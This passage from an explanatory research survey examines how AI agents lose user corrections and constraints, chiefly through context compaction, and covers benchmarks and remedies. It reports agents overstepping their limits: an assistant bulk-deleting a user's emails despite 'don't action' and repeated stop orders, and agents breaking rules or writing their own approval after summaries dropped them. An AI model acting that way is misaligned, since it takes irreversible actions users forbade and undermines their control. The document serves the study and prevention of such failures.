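GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts and could give each attempt more than one label. "Forgotten requirement" and "technical implementation bug" each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings made up about 14%, and requirements the simulated user never mentioned made up about 12%. Most of the rest were regressions.

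One of the forgotten requirements closely resembles a standing correction that the agent did not apply everywhere it was relevant. The user asked for a notification when a message consumer was cancelled, then for a way to promote a consumer manually, and later for the same notification to reach any consumer that lost its active role. The agent added manual promotion but did not notify the consumer that a promotion displaced.

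Some regressions also mean that the user would have to repeat a correction. In another task, the user specified what should happen when a setting was missing, and the agent implemented it, but later revisions broke that behaviour. The benchmark classifies this as a regression because the agent had once got it right. Neither label shows whether the original message was still in the agent's context when the failure occurred.

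### Corrections made by editing the code

Users also correct agents by changing the files themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports user edits in 59.0% of *SWE-chat* sessions. An edit shows the agent what the user wants in one place, but the agent has to notice the change and work out whether it applies elsewhere.

In the benchmark, a simulated user edits code while the agent is fixing a software bug. The edits look plausible but are designed to conflict with the task, so the agent has to change or remove them to succeed. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the system applies the edit with a message attributing it to the user. The system can try to apply the edit up to three times, even if the agent has removed it.

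| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the user's edits. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting edit was still active at the end. The share was 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, whose failures more often came from replacing the edit with another faulty fix. An edit that remains in place does not show that the agent noticed it and chose to respect it. In a smaller test, applying the edit without a message reduced success for all four models, and adding the message did not consistently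 help.

These results show little about whether agents preserve correct edits. In a sample of runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the user's final edit in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 80%. That was appropriate because the edits conflicted with the task. But if a user had changed their mind and put the same edit back three times, removing it again would be a serious failure to accept a correction. In a control experiment, helpful edits changed the average success rate by only 0.1 points, but success meant that the software passed its tests, which it could do even if the agent had removed a helpful edit.

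An agent can also erase a user's edit without ever seeing it. This happens when the user changes a file after the agent has read it, and the agent then writes back a version based on the old contents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reproduced this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI when the agent wrote the file through a terminal command. The built-in file-writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also overwrote the user's change, but Claude Code's built-in tool rejected the write because the file had changed since the agent last read it.

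## What context compaction removes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source AI personal assistant called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. According to posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue sent three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, and then had to run to the computer that hosted it.

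Yue wrote that the workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this diagnosis to her but adds no log or summary that could confirm it. Another cause is possible. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new instructions.

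In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled version of the incident. An agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a working delete tool, but was supposed to review 460 emails and only suggest deletions. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 13 when the user restated the constraint.

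The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers produced them by continuing each of 20 runs five times from the same summary. Five of the 20 summaries included the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from those summaries (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had omitted the constraint (37%). Compaction can therefore cause the kind of failure Yue described, though it may not have caused hers.

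### How a compaction proceeds

Compaction starts when the conversation reaches a set size. Wang and colleagues write the condition as:

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's context limit, and α is a fraction that the harness's developers choose. The 100,000-token histories in the main experiments correspond to an α of about 0.8 for a 128,000-token window. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, defaults to 0.9, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Other systems use a fixed number of tokens. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, which describes a service for developers who build on Claude, the default trigger is 150,000 tokens.

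The model that writes the summary is often the one doing the work. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should provide continuity and include "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention the user's constraints. The prompt from the OpenClaw experiment, called Pi, is more specific and requires fixed sections for the goal, the progress and the next steps, as well as one headed "Constraints & Preferences".

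Anthropic's service puts the summary in a special block and drops every message before that block. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, compaction shortened a 100,000-token input by an average factor of 182.

Systems differ in what they keep word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that summarizes only the older turns and leaves the recent ones intact. After compaction, Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session and re-reads up to five recently modified files. But Anthropic warns that file-specific rules, which load partway through a session, are part of the message history and are summarized with the rest of it.

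OpenClaw also keeps recent messages intact, and its current design makes some allowance for corrections. OpenClaw's *Compaction* caps the summarizing model's input at 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, half of that space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages, because these contain "the asks, decisions and corrections". The system trims each of these older messages to 2,000 characters and, if they still don't all fit, selects some from across the history. With a million-token window, compaction starts at 750,000 tokens, so the summarizing model may receive only about 5% of the conversation. If the summary times out during automatic compaction and there is no earlier one to reuse, OpenClaw can drop the older messages from the context without summarizing them.

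The exact words of the correction about the logger therefore survive only if the system keeps recent messages and compaction comes soon afterwards.

### How often side constraints survive

CONPACT, Wang and colleagues' test suite, measures how often side constraints make it into the compacted text. It covers five types:

| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
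| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its reply | Use bullet points only |

The logger rule fits best under preference, since both methods would print the error and the user has chosen one. The researchers wrote three constraints of each type and inserted each of the 15 into 50 long histories, giving 750 instances per compaction condition. In the main experiment, the constraint appeared once, at the end of the user's first message, after the words "For the rest of this session".

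The histories came from three sources. The tool-use histories joined about seven agent runs on average, and the chat histories joined about 128 conversations on related topics. Each research history was a single long run in which an agent searched the web after one user request.

GPT-5.4 measured retention by checking the compacted text against the constraint and judging whether a reader could still recover the constraint as an instruction for the session. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on all 50 cases in a blind check.

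| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important tokens) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
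| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline result is 17%, the average of these 24 figures, which cover very different methods. The two that don't write a summary retained almost nothing, the open-weight models averaged about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, although its histories were more than twice as long and it had only 300 instances per source. A section for constraints in the prompt helped a lot in the tool-use and research histories but not in the chats, which had hundreds of user messages.

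### From the summary to behaviour

CONPACT also tests compliance. After compaction, gpt-oss-120b receives a new request and chooses between two responses, one of which breaks the constraint. The researchers combine the results into a score called effective retention:

ER = (C_compacted − C_without) / (C_restated − C_without)

- C_compacted is the share of compliant choices when the constraint was in the history before compaction.
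- C_without is the share when the model sees the full history and the constraint was never in it. This is how often the model would comply anyway.
- C_restated is the share when the constraint comes after the summary, immediately before the new request. This is the best result the researchers could expect.

A score of 1 means that compaction did not reduce the constraint's effect, and 0 means that the constraint no longer had any effect. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on the tool-use histories, the three shares were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so effective retention was (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 0.28.

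In this case, most of the missing 0.72 comes from the model neglecting an old instruction that is still in its context. When the model had the full history, with the constraint in the first message, it complied only 65.1% of the time, and using that figure in place of C_compacted in the formula gives 0.36. Compaction accounts for the further drop from 0.36 to 0.28. In the research histories, compaction caused a larger drop, from about 0.46 to 0.15.

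Compaction did even more damage when the model could write its own response or call a tool instead of choosing between two answers. On the six constraints that suited this format, compliance was 27.8% without the constraint, 73.4% with it in the full history, and 31.8% after compaction. By the same formula, the score fell from about 0.63 to 0.06.

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written naturally in GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes) and paired them with the runs of coding agents that had worked on those issues. One constraint was to ignore certain errors about sending tracing information. No compaction method retained more than 28.6% of these constraints. But even with LLMLingua-2, which retained 0.8%, the model chose the compliant response 80.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the method that retained the most. In most cases, the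 remaining context or the model's usual behavior was probably enough to lead it to the compliant response.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

Retention of constraints reached about 90% when the tool-use histories were only 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the histories grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens to summarize a 10,000-token history and 631 tokens to summarize a 100,000-token one. The longer history's summary had to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space, which left less room for any one constraint.

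Constraints stated later in the history survived compaction more often. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the first two figures to 59% and 70% but left the last almost unchanged at 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that distance from the summarization prompt, which comes right after the history, explains the pattern. Users tend to type corrections partway through a task, so corrections may survive the first compaction more often than the main results suggest. But a correction that makes it into the summary sits near the start of the new context when the next compaction comes.

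Repeating a constraint also helped. In the chat histories, retention rose quickly between one and ten mentions and levelled off at around 30, far more than most people would be willing to make.

The wording of a constraint made a moderate difference to whether it was retained. With the Anthropic prompt on the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b retained 9.1% of plainly worded constraints. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, adding "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. A developer who types only "Use the project's logger, not print" is using the plain wording, which was retained least often of the four.

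Process constraints generally survived compaction least often. Most of the summarizing models retained preferences most often, but even the strongest open-weight set-up kept only 36% of them.

### Repeated compactions

A long task can involve many compactions, and each summary is based on the one before. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through such tasks on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The rules, given in the opening message, prohibit copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness whose summarization prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist.

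A judging model checked every summary for the three rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed closely with it. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher than these:

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share remaining | Share remaining if every compaction lost as much as the first |
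|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 0.12 | under 0.0001 |

The last column assumes that each rule has a 0.69 chance of surviving each compaction. At that rate, about 0.03 of the rules would survive ten compactions (0.69 to the tenth power), but about 0.36 remained. Rules kept disappearing after the first compaction, but much more slowly.

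Differences between models may explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 and lost all three in 80% of its summaries. Suppose 40% of runs use a model that preserves each rule with probability 0.98 at each compaction, and the rest use a model that preserves each with probability 0.5. The average share of rules remaining would be 0.69 after one compaction and 0.33 after ten, because the second model loses nearly all its rules in the first few compactions while the first loses them slowly.

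The mix of models behind the real curve also changes as the number of compactions rises. At the lowest compaction threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later points therefore probably come mostly from the two GPT models, and few runs reach the 30th compaction. Part of the apparent loss after the tenth compaction could come from Opus runs dropping out of the data. Some rules may also last longer than others, or a rule may be easy to copy into the next summary once it is in one summary's list of instructions.

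These losses may not show up in benchmark scores. Compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change task performance for Opus and GPT-5.4. The agents could recover the goal and their progress by rereading their own files, but those files did not contain the rules.

### Constraints in real sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions from *SWE-chat* in which Claude Code had compacted the conversation. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary preserved them. It judged that 19% had been lost. A second, stricter model from another company put the loss at 24.5%.

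How often summaries dropped an instruction depended heavily on its type. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, such as adding a particular warning to the program. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. The sample had only 39 process instructions, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%.

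Salle and colleagues' explanation is that a summarizing model keeps what is needed to continue the work. A feature requirement is part of the work, and once the agent has built the feature, the code also records it. An instruction to pause for review is not recorded in the code, and many standing corrections are like it. The logger rule is in between, because files the agent has already fixed will contain calls to the logger.

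This 81% and CONPACT's 17% come from different situations. The 17% includes two methods that write no summary and several small open-weight models, whereas Claude Code's summaries came from Anthropic's much stronger models. CONPACT also mentions each constraint only once, at the start of a very long history that is often stitched together from unrelated tasks. A real session usually concerns one project, and users can state a constraint late or repeat it. The agent may also restate it while working.

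The constraints also differ. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which CONPACT leaves out because they are part of the task itself. But this explains only part of the gap, since about 64% of the process instructions in the real sessions also survived. The judges also applied different standards. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction.

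The figures from real sessions are the better guide for users of current coding agents. They indicate that a single compaction loses perhaps a third of instructions about how to work. But those figures cover only the next summary, and the ProgramBench results suggest that later summaries lose more.

### When a lost rule is broken

Losing a rule matters only if the agent then breaks it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens, using sessions that began with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and continued with routine work and then a request that the rule prohibited. With the full conversation in context, seven models committed no violations in 189 sessions. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions. When the rule had never been included, they did what it would have prohibited in 47%.

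A further experiment with the model GLM-5.1 tested whether the violations came from the missing rule or from other effects of compaction. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full conversation in its context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries. Violation rates were between 7% and 13% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, whichever model acted on it, and between 33% and 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it. Chen concludes that the summarizing model determines the outcome, but the wide range with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summaries shows that the acting model matters too. The exact figures are uncertain because each pairing had only 15 sessions.

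Arbitrary rules were most at risk. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models tend to respect the safety norms without a reminder. Most user corrections are more like the company policies, because a model has no reason to avoid print statements in a particular project unless someone has told it to. However, Chen deliberately used very short summaries. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

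In more natural settings, the link between lost rules and violations is weaker. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues excluded runs that had already broken a rule before their first compaction. In the remaining runs, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the latest summary and 0.3% of those still in it before the next compaction. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Another 24 dropped constraints never became relevant again. In both settings, agents violated dropped rules at a higher rate, as expected, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

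## Ways to carry corrections through compaction

A summary can give the agent enough to continue its work but still omit a correction. Researchers have tested three remedies directly on user constraints: a separate list, a more explicit summarization prompt, and a reminder after compaction. They have judged most other remedies by whether the agent completes its task, which it can often do while ignoring a correction.

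### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues built an extractor that copies constraints out of the conversation before compaction can lose them. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives that message, the agent's previous message and the registry, which is the list of constraints saved so far. The agent's message helps the model interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the registry helps it avoid duplicates. The model condenses each instruction that should last into one sentence, which the system adds to the registry. At compaction, the harness places the registry after the summary, so no later summary can overwrite it.

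The table compares the registry with ordinary compaction, averaged over the six methods tested on 100,000-token histories:

| Histories | Constraints kept in compacted text | Constraints kept in registry | Compliance without registry | Compliance with registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

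Asking for constraints in the summarization prompt takes less compute than running the extractor. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint the user had set. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extractor probably does better because it reads one message at a time, while the summarizing model has to find the constraint among 100,000 tokens and fit it into a short text.

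Extraction took 0.03 seconds for a research history, which has one user message, and at most about 13 seconds for a chat history, which averages 257 user messages.

Compliance was also much higher with the registry than with the uncompacted history, where it was 59% to 71%. The registry moves the constraint to the end of the context, just before the test request, so it helps when the model neglects a constraint that is still in context as well as when compaction loses one. A working agent would soon add many tool results after the registry, and this test doesn't show whether the benefit would last.

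The extractor may also miss many ordinary corrections. Its prompt tells the model to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply several turns later, after an unrelated question, and to discard uncertain cases and "one-off corrections". The test constraints began with "For the rest of this session", but an ordinary correction like "Use the project's logger, not print" doesn't say how long it applies. The retention figures also don't penalize storing an instruction that should have lapsed. Because the extractor only adds entries, the registry could end up with both rules if a user later allows print statements.

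### Restating the correction

In the inbox experiment, restating the constraint after compaction reduced the share of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30% to 13%. Sessions with and without the reminder resumed from the same summaries and mailboxes. The scripted user gave the reminder once, in the first message after compaction. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

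The summary may have weakened the reminder's effect. In one session without a reminder, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the original task was only to suggest deletions. A reminder added to a summary like that would contradict the stated goal.

A long session also gives the agent many chances to break the rule. When Wang and colleagues placed a constraint just before a single multiple-choice question, the model complied between 93.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the compaction method and the histories. Suppose an agent complies 99% of the time and has 14 independent opportunities to delete something. The chance of at least one violation is:

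1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.13

A reminder takes the user only a sentence, but the user has to notice that compaction has happened and remember which corrections still matter. A harness can remind the agent automatically by using a registry or reloading a rule file. A failure rate of 13% of sessions is still too high to rely on a reminder alone for actions that are hard to undo.

### Shortening the context without rewriting it

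In most agent runs, the user writes only a small part of the text. The tool-use histories in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged about 120 turns, nine of them from the user. A harness can therefore free a lot of space by removing old tool outputs, without changing the user's messages.

Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested a version of this called observation masking, in which the harness replaces each tool output with a short marker after a set number of turns. According to Salle and colleagues, masking solved as many tasks as model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and cost less. Both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt in context, so neither could lose the rules in it.

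Salle and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call tool-output pruning. After every agent turn, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of the most recent tool output and clears older outputs if this would free at least 20,000 tokens. It leaves the tool names and arguments, so the agent can still see which commands it ran. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, scores stayed close to those with summaries alone.

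However, they combined pruning with summarization, because the remaining messages and tool calls still accumulate. Pruning delays the summary that replaces the user's words, but doesn't make that summary any more likely to keep a correction. It also saves no space in a long chat without tools, and an agent that needs a cleared output again may have to rerun the command.

Another option is to save the original history alongside the model's summary. Salle and colleagues wrote every message, tool call and output to a file before each compaction, and the summary told the agent where to find it. This did not raise benchmark scores. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That fall is uncertain because the researchers ran each configuration only twice on each of three papers.

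Their explanation is that benchmark agents have little need for the saved history, because the agents' files already hold most of what a summary omits. A correction typed into a conversation may exist nowhere else, so the saved history could matter much more to a real user.

But the agent would still need a reason to open the file. It will notice that a summary omits the location of a test script as soon as it tries to run the tests. However, if the summary omits the rule about the logger, the agent can write a working print statement with no sign that it has missed a rule.

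### Checking the summary before the agent relies on it

Normally, an agent waits while a model writes the summary and then continues from it. Its later behaviour can't reveal what the summary lost, because it already depends on the summary. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, lets the agent keep working with the full context while the summarizing model runs in parallel. During this time, the agent completed an average of 2.1 steps on web-browsing tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks.

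A judging model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent used in those steps, and whether it supports the same plan. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps. Otherwise, the system repairs the specific omission or error. In the earlier example, a summary expanded the removal of a function from one file to all files. An agent with the original context would have left the second file alone and started testing, so the judge could have detected the conflict before the agent adopted the summary.

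Chen and colleagues tested two open-weight models on coding and browsing tasks, with three compaction thresholds for each combination. Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction and reduced running time by 11.3% to 39.7%. On coding tasks, running the two processes in parallel without the judge saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. The method needs spare computing capacity to run both processes at once.

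Slipstream is best at protecting information the agent needs immediately. On coding tasks, 88% of the compaction errors that affected the agent's behaviour first did so within three steps. But a correction may not matter until much later. If the agent spends the next four steps running tests, those steps won't show whether it still follows the rule about the logger, and the judge can approve a summary that omits the rule.

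A summary can also contain information that neither the user nor the tools supplied. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examines 35 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in a summary. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three. In 15 runs, the summary had changed the meaning of the user's request.

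One task from the main tests shows how this happens. The user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. Compaction could distort a user's correction in the same way.

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, divides a finished summary into entries and retrieves relevant passages from the tool outputs. A model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, estimates whether each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The system deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts:

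| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary summaries | With source judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench | MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The judge cost less than $0.002 per task. The agent and the summarizing model together used 1.3% to 8.0% fewer tokens because the summaries became shorter.

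The check has to run at every compaction because the model keeps writing new unsupported plans and decisions. In the ordinary summaries, only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four.

In its present form, the method could lose user corrections because it doesn't count the user's messages as a source. That was safe in these benchmarks, where the user gives a single instruction that always stays in the context. In a longer conversation, a correction typed at step 40 might not appear in any tool output, so the judge could delete the summary's only record of it. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would have to count as a source in such conversations, but they have not tested this.

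Even in the paper's tests, the judge once deleted a correct note to text only newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the original instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not, and it failed two of three attempts.

### Training models to work with summaries

The choice of summarizing model can affect how well the agent performs. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that wrote a coding agent's summaries. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% across three summarizing models.

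They then trained a single model to do the work and write the summaries, using reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. When the context fills up during a training task, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The outcome of the whole task determines the reward for both its actions and its summaries. Because an early summary is further from that outcome, the method scales down its training signal:

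adjusted signal = (γλ)^N × local signal

N is the number of trained tokens after that part of the run, and γ and λ are settings that control how quickly credit fades with distance.

CompactionRL raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the researchers trained the model on compacted tasks but not on the summary text, it reached 64.5% and 21.7%. Learning to write better summaries therefore seems to have added to the gain, especially on Terminal-Bench.

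The reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. Li and colleagues left out a reward for summary quality because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent needs. Training can therefore teach a model to keep a user's constraint if breaking it makes the task fail, but it doesn't directly reward keeping the rule about the logger if the tests also pass with print statements.

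Data from Salle and colleagues show that a task score can miss rule violations. The average score stayed within 0.07 of the task average across runs with different numbers of compactions. When they scored every run that broke a rule as zero, the average was 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction and 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. This does not prove that compaction caused the violations, since runs with more compactions were also longer and few runs broke a rule. But a reward based on the original score would not penalize those violations.

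Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a reward for behaving as the model would have behaved with its full history. After each compaction, the model acts from the summary. The training system then calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each token if it still had the original context. In simplified form, the objective is:

J = task reward − λD

D = Σ KL(behaviour with summary ‖ behaviour with full history)

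KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum covers each token the model writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. The setting λ, which is unrelated to the λ in CompactionRL, determines how heavily this difference is weighted relative to task success.

Suppose that with the full history, the model would choose the logger with probability 0.9 and print with probability 0.1. If a summary omits the correction and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence at that choice is:

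0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

If the summary keeps the correction and the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is only about 0.01. RECAP could therefore reward a summary for keeping a correction even if no test checks it.

This works only if the correction becomes relevant before the next compaction and the model would have followed it with the full history. If the model already ignored the logger rule, training would reinforce that behavior. The training tasks were research questions and software bugs, with the original instruction always in the context, so they did not test corrections that users make mid-task.

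With a 32,000-token context, Qwen3.5-4B trained with RECAP reached 62.8% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% when trained on task reward alone. RECAP needed no extra task attempts during training. But like CompactionRL, it requires access to the model's weights, so a user of a commercial agent can't apply it.

### Errors that a later correction cannot repair

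A summary can also make it impossible for a model to act on a correction the user gives later. Kwon (2026) studied this in *Reclaim Evaluation* by leading models into a known mistake, compressing the conversation into a short note, and then telling the models where the mistake was without giving the right answer.

In one example, a model has to calculate the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. It accepts a false subtotal of $27 for the pens and concludes that everything costs $28 + $27 = $55. After compression, the user says that the subtotal for the pens is wrong. What the model can do depends on the note:

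- If the note contains only "the total is $55", the quantities and prices are gone and the model can't calculate the right total. If it also contains the $27 subtotal, the model can work out that the notebooks cost $28, but still not what the pens cost.
- If the note contains the quantities and prices but not the total, the model can calculate 7 × $4 + 9 × $2 = $46.

On τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the model reached the right answer in at most 14% of cases when the note kept the conclusion but dropped its source, and in 60% to 100% of cases when the note kept the source. Kwon calls this share the reclaim rate. Both kinds of note had the same length limit, and adding neutral filler to the notes without sources did not help, so the difference came from what the notes contained.

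A wrong conclusion in memory can also be worse than no memory. When the source was gone, four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong value, although they declined to answer when their memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined in both cases. But when a form required a value, they entered the wrong one 72% to 100% of the time, and never did so with an empty memory.

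The logger correction avoids this problem because it includes what the agent should do instead. A correction like "You've counted the failed payments wrong" doesn't include the right answer, so the agent can act on it only if it still has the payment records or can find them again. A summarization prompt can request source data instead of conclusions. With one such prompt, notes had reclaim rates of 49% to 88% when a weaker model wrote them and 100% when a frontier model did. The approach works best when the source is short and easy to identify. If the source doesn't fit in the note, the model may calculate a wrong answer from the part that remains, unless that part is marked as incomplete.

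A rewrite can also undo something the agent already had right. In one of Chen and colleagues' browsing runs, the agent had correctly identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary changed the name to Jeffrey Hudson. The agent then searched for the wrong person and never returned to the right one. If a user had supplied the name Tom Thumb as a correction, the summary would have replaced it with the wrong name. Kwon found that when each memory feeds into the next, one such error can spread through the later steps, and pointing it out doesn't repair it unless someone supplies the right answer again.

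## Turning a correction into a stored rule

Even a correction that survives every compaction is unavailable to the agent in a new session unless the user or the system has saved it elsewhere. If the user leaves this to the system, it has to find the correction in the conversation and rewrite it so that it makes sense without the original exchange.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, give an example that is easy to miss: "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts." Suppose an analyst types this while an agent is writing a report on a company called Acme. To make the remark useful next week, a system has to:

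1. recognize it as a correction, although it sounds like an afterthought
2. decide whether it should outlast the Acme report
3. extract the behaviour, with its scope, conditions and exceptions
4. compare the result with the rules it already has
5. save it where a later session will find it

Mistakes in the third step are hard to spot, because a bad extraction can look perfectly reasonable:

| Stored text | What could happen later |
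|---|---|
| "The Acme report needs USD symbols" | The agent leaves the symbol out of the next company's report |
| "The user works in US dollars" | The agent knows a fact about the user but has no instruction |
| "Show all amounts in US dollars" | The agent converts euro amounts that the analyst wanted left alone |
| "Put the USD symbol next to numbers" | The agent reports that Acme has $240 employees |

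A better rule would be "In financial reports, put the USD symbol next to amounts in US dollars." But even this rule contains guesses, because the analyst didn't mention reports in general or other currencies.

### Learning from edits

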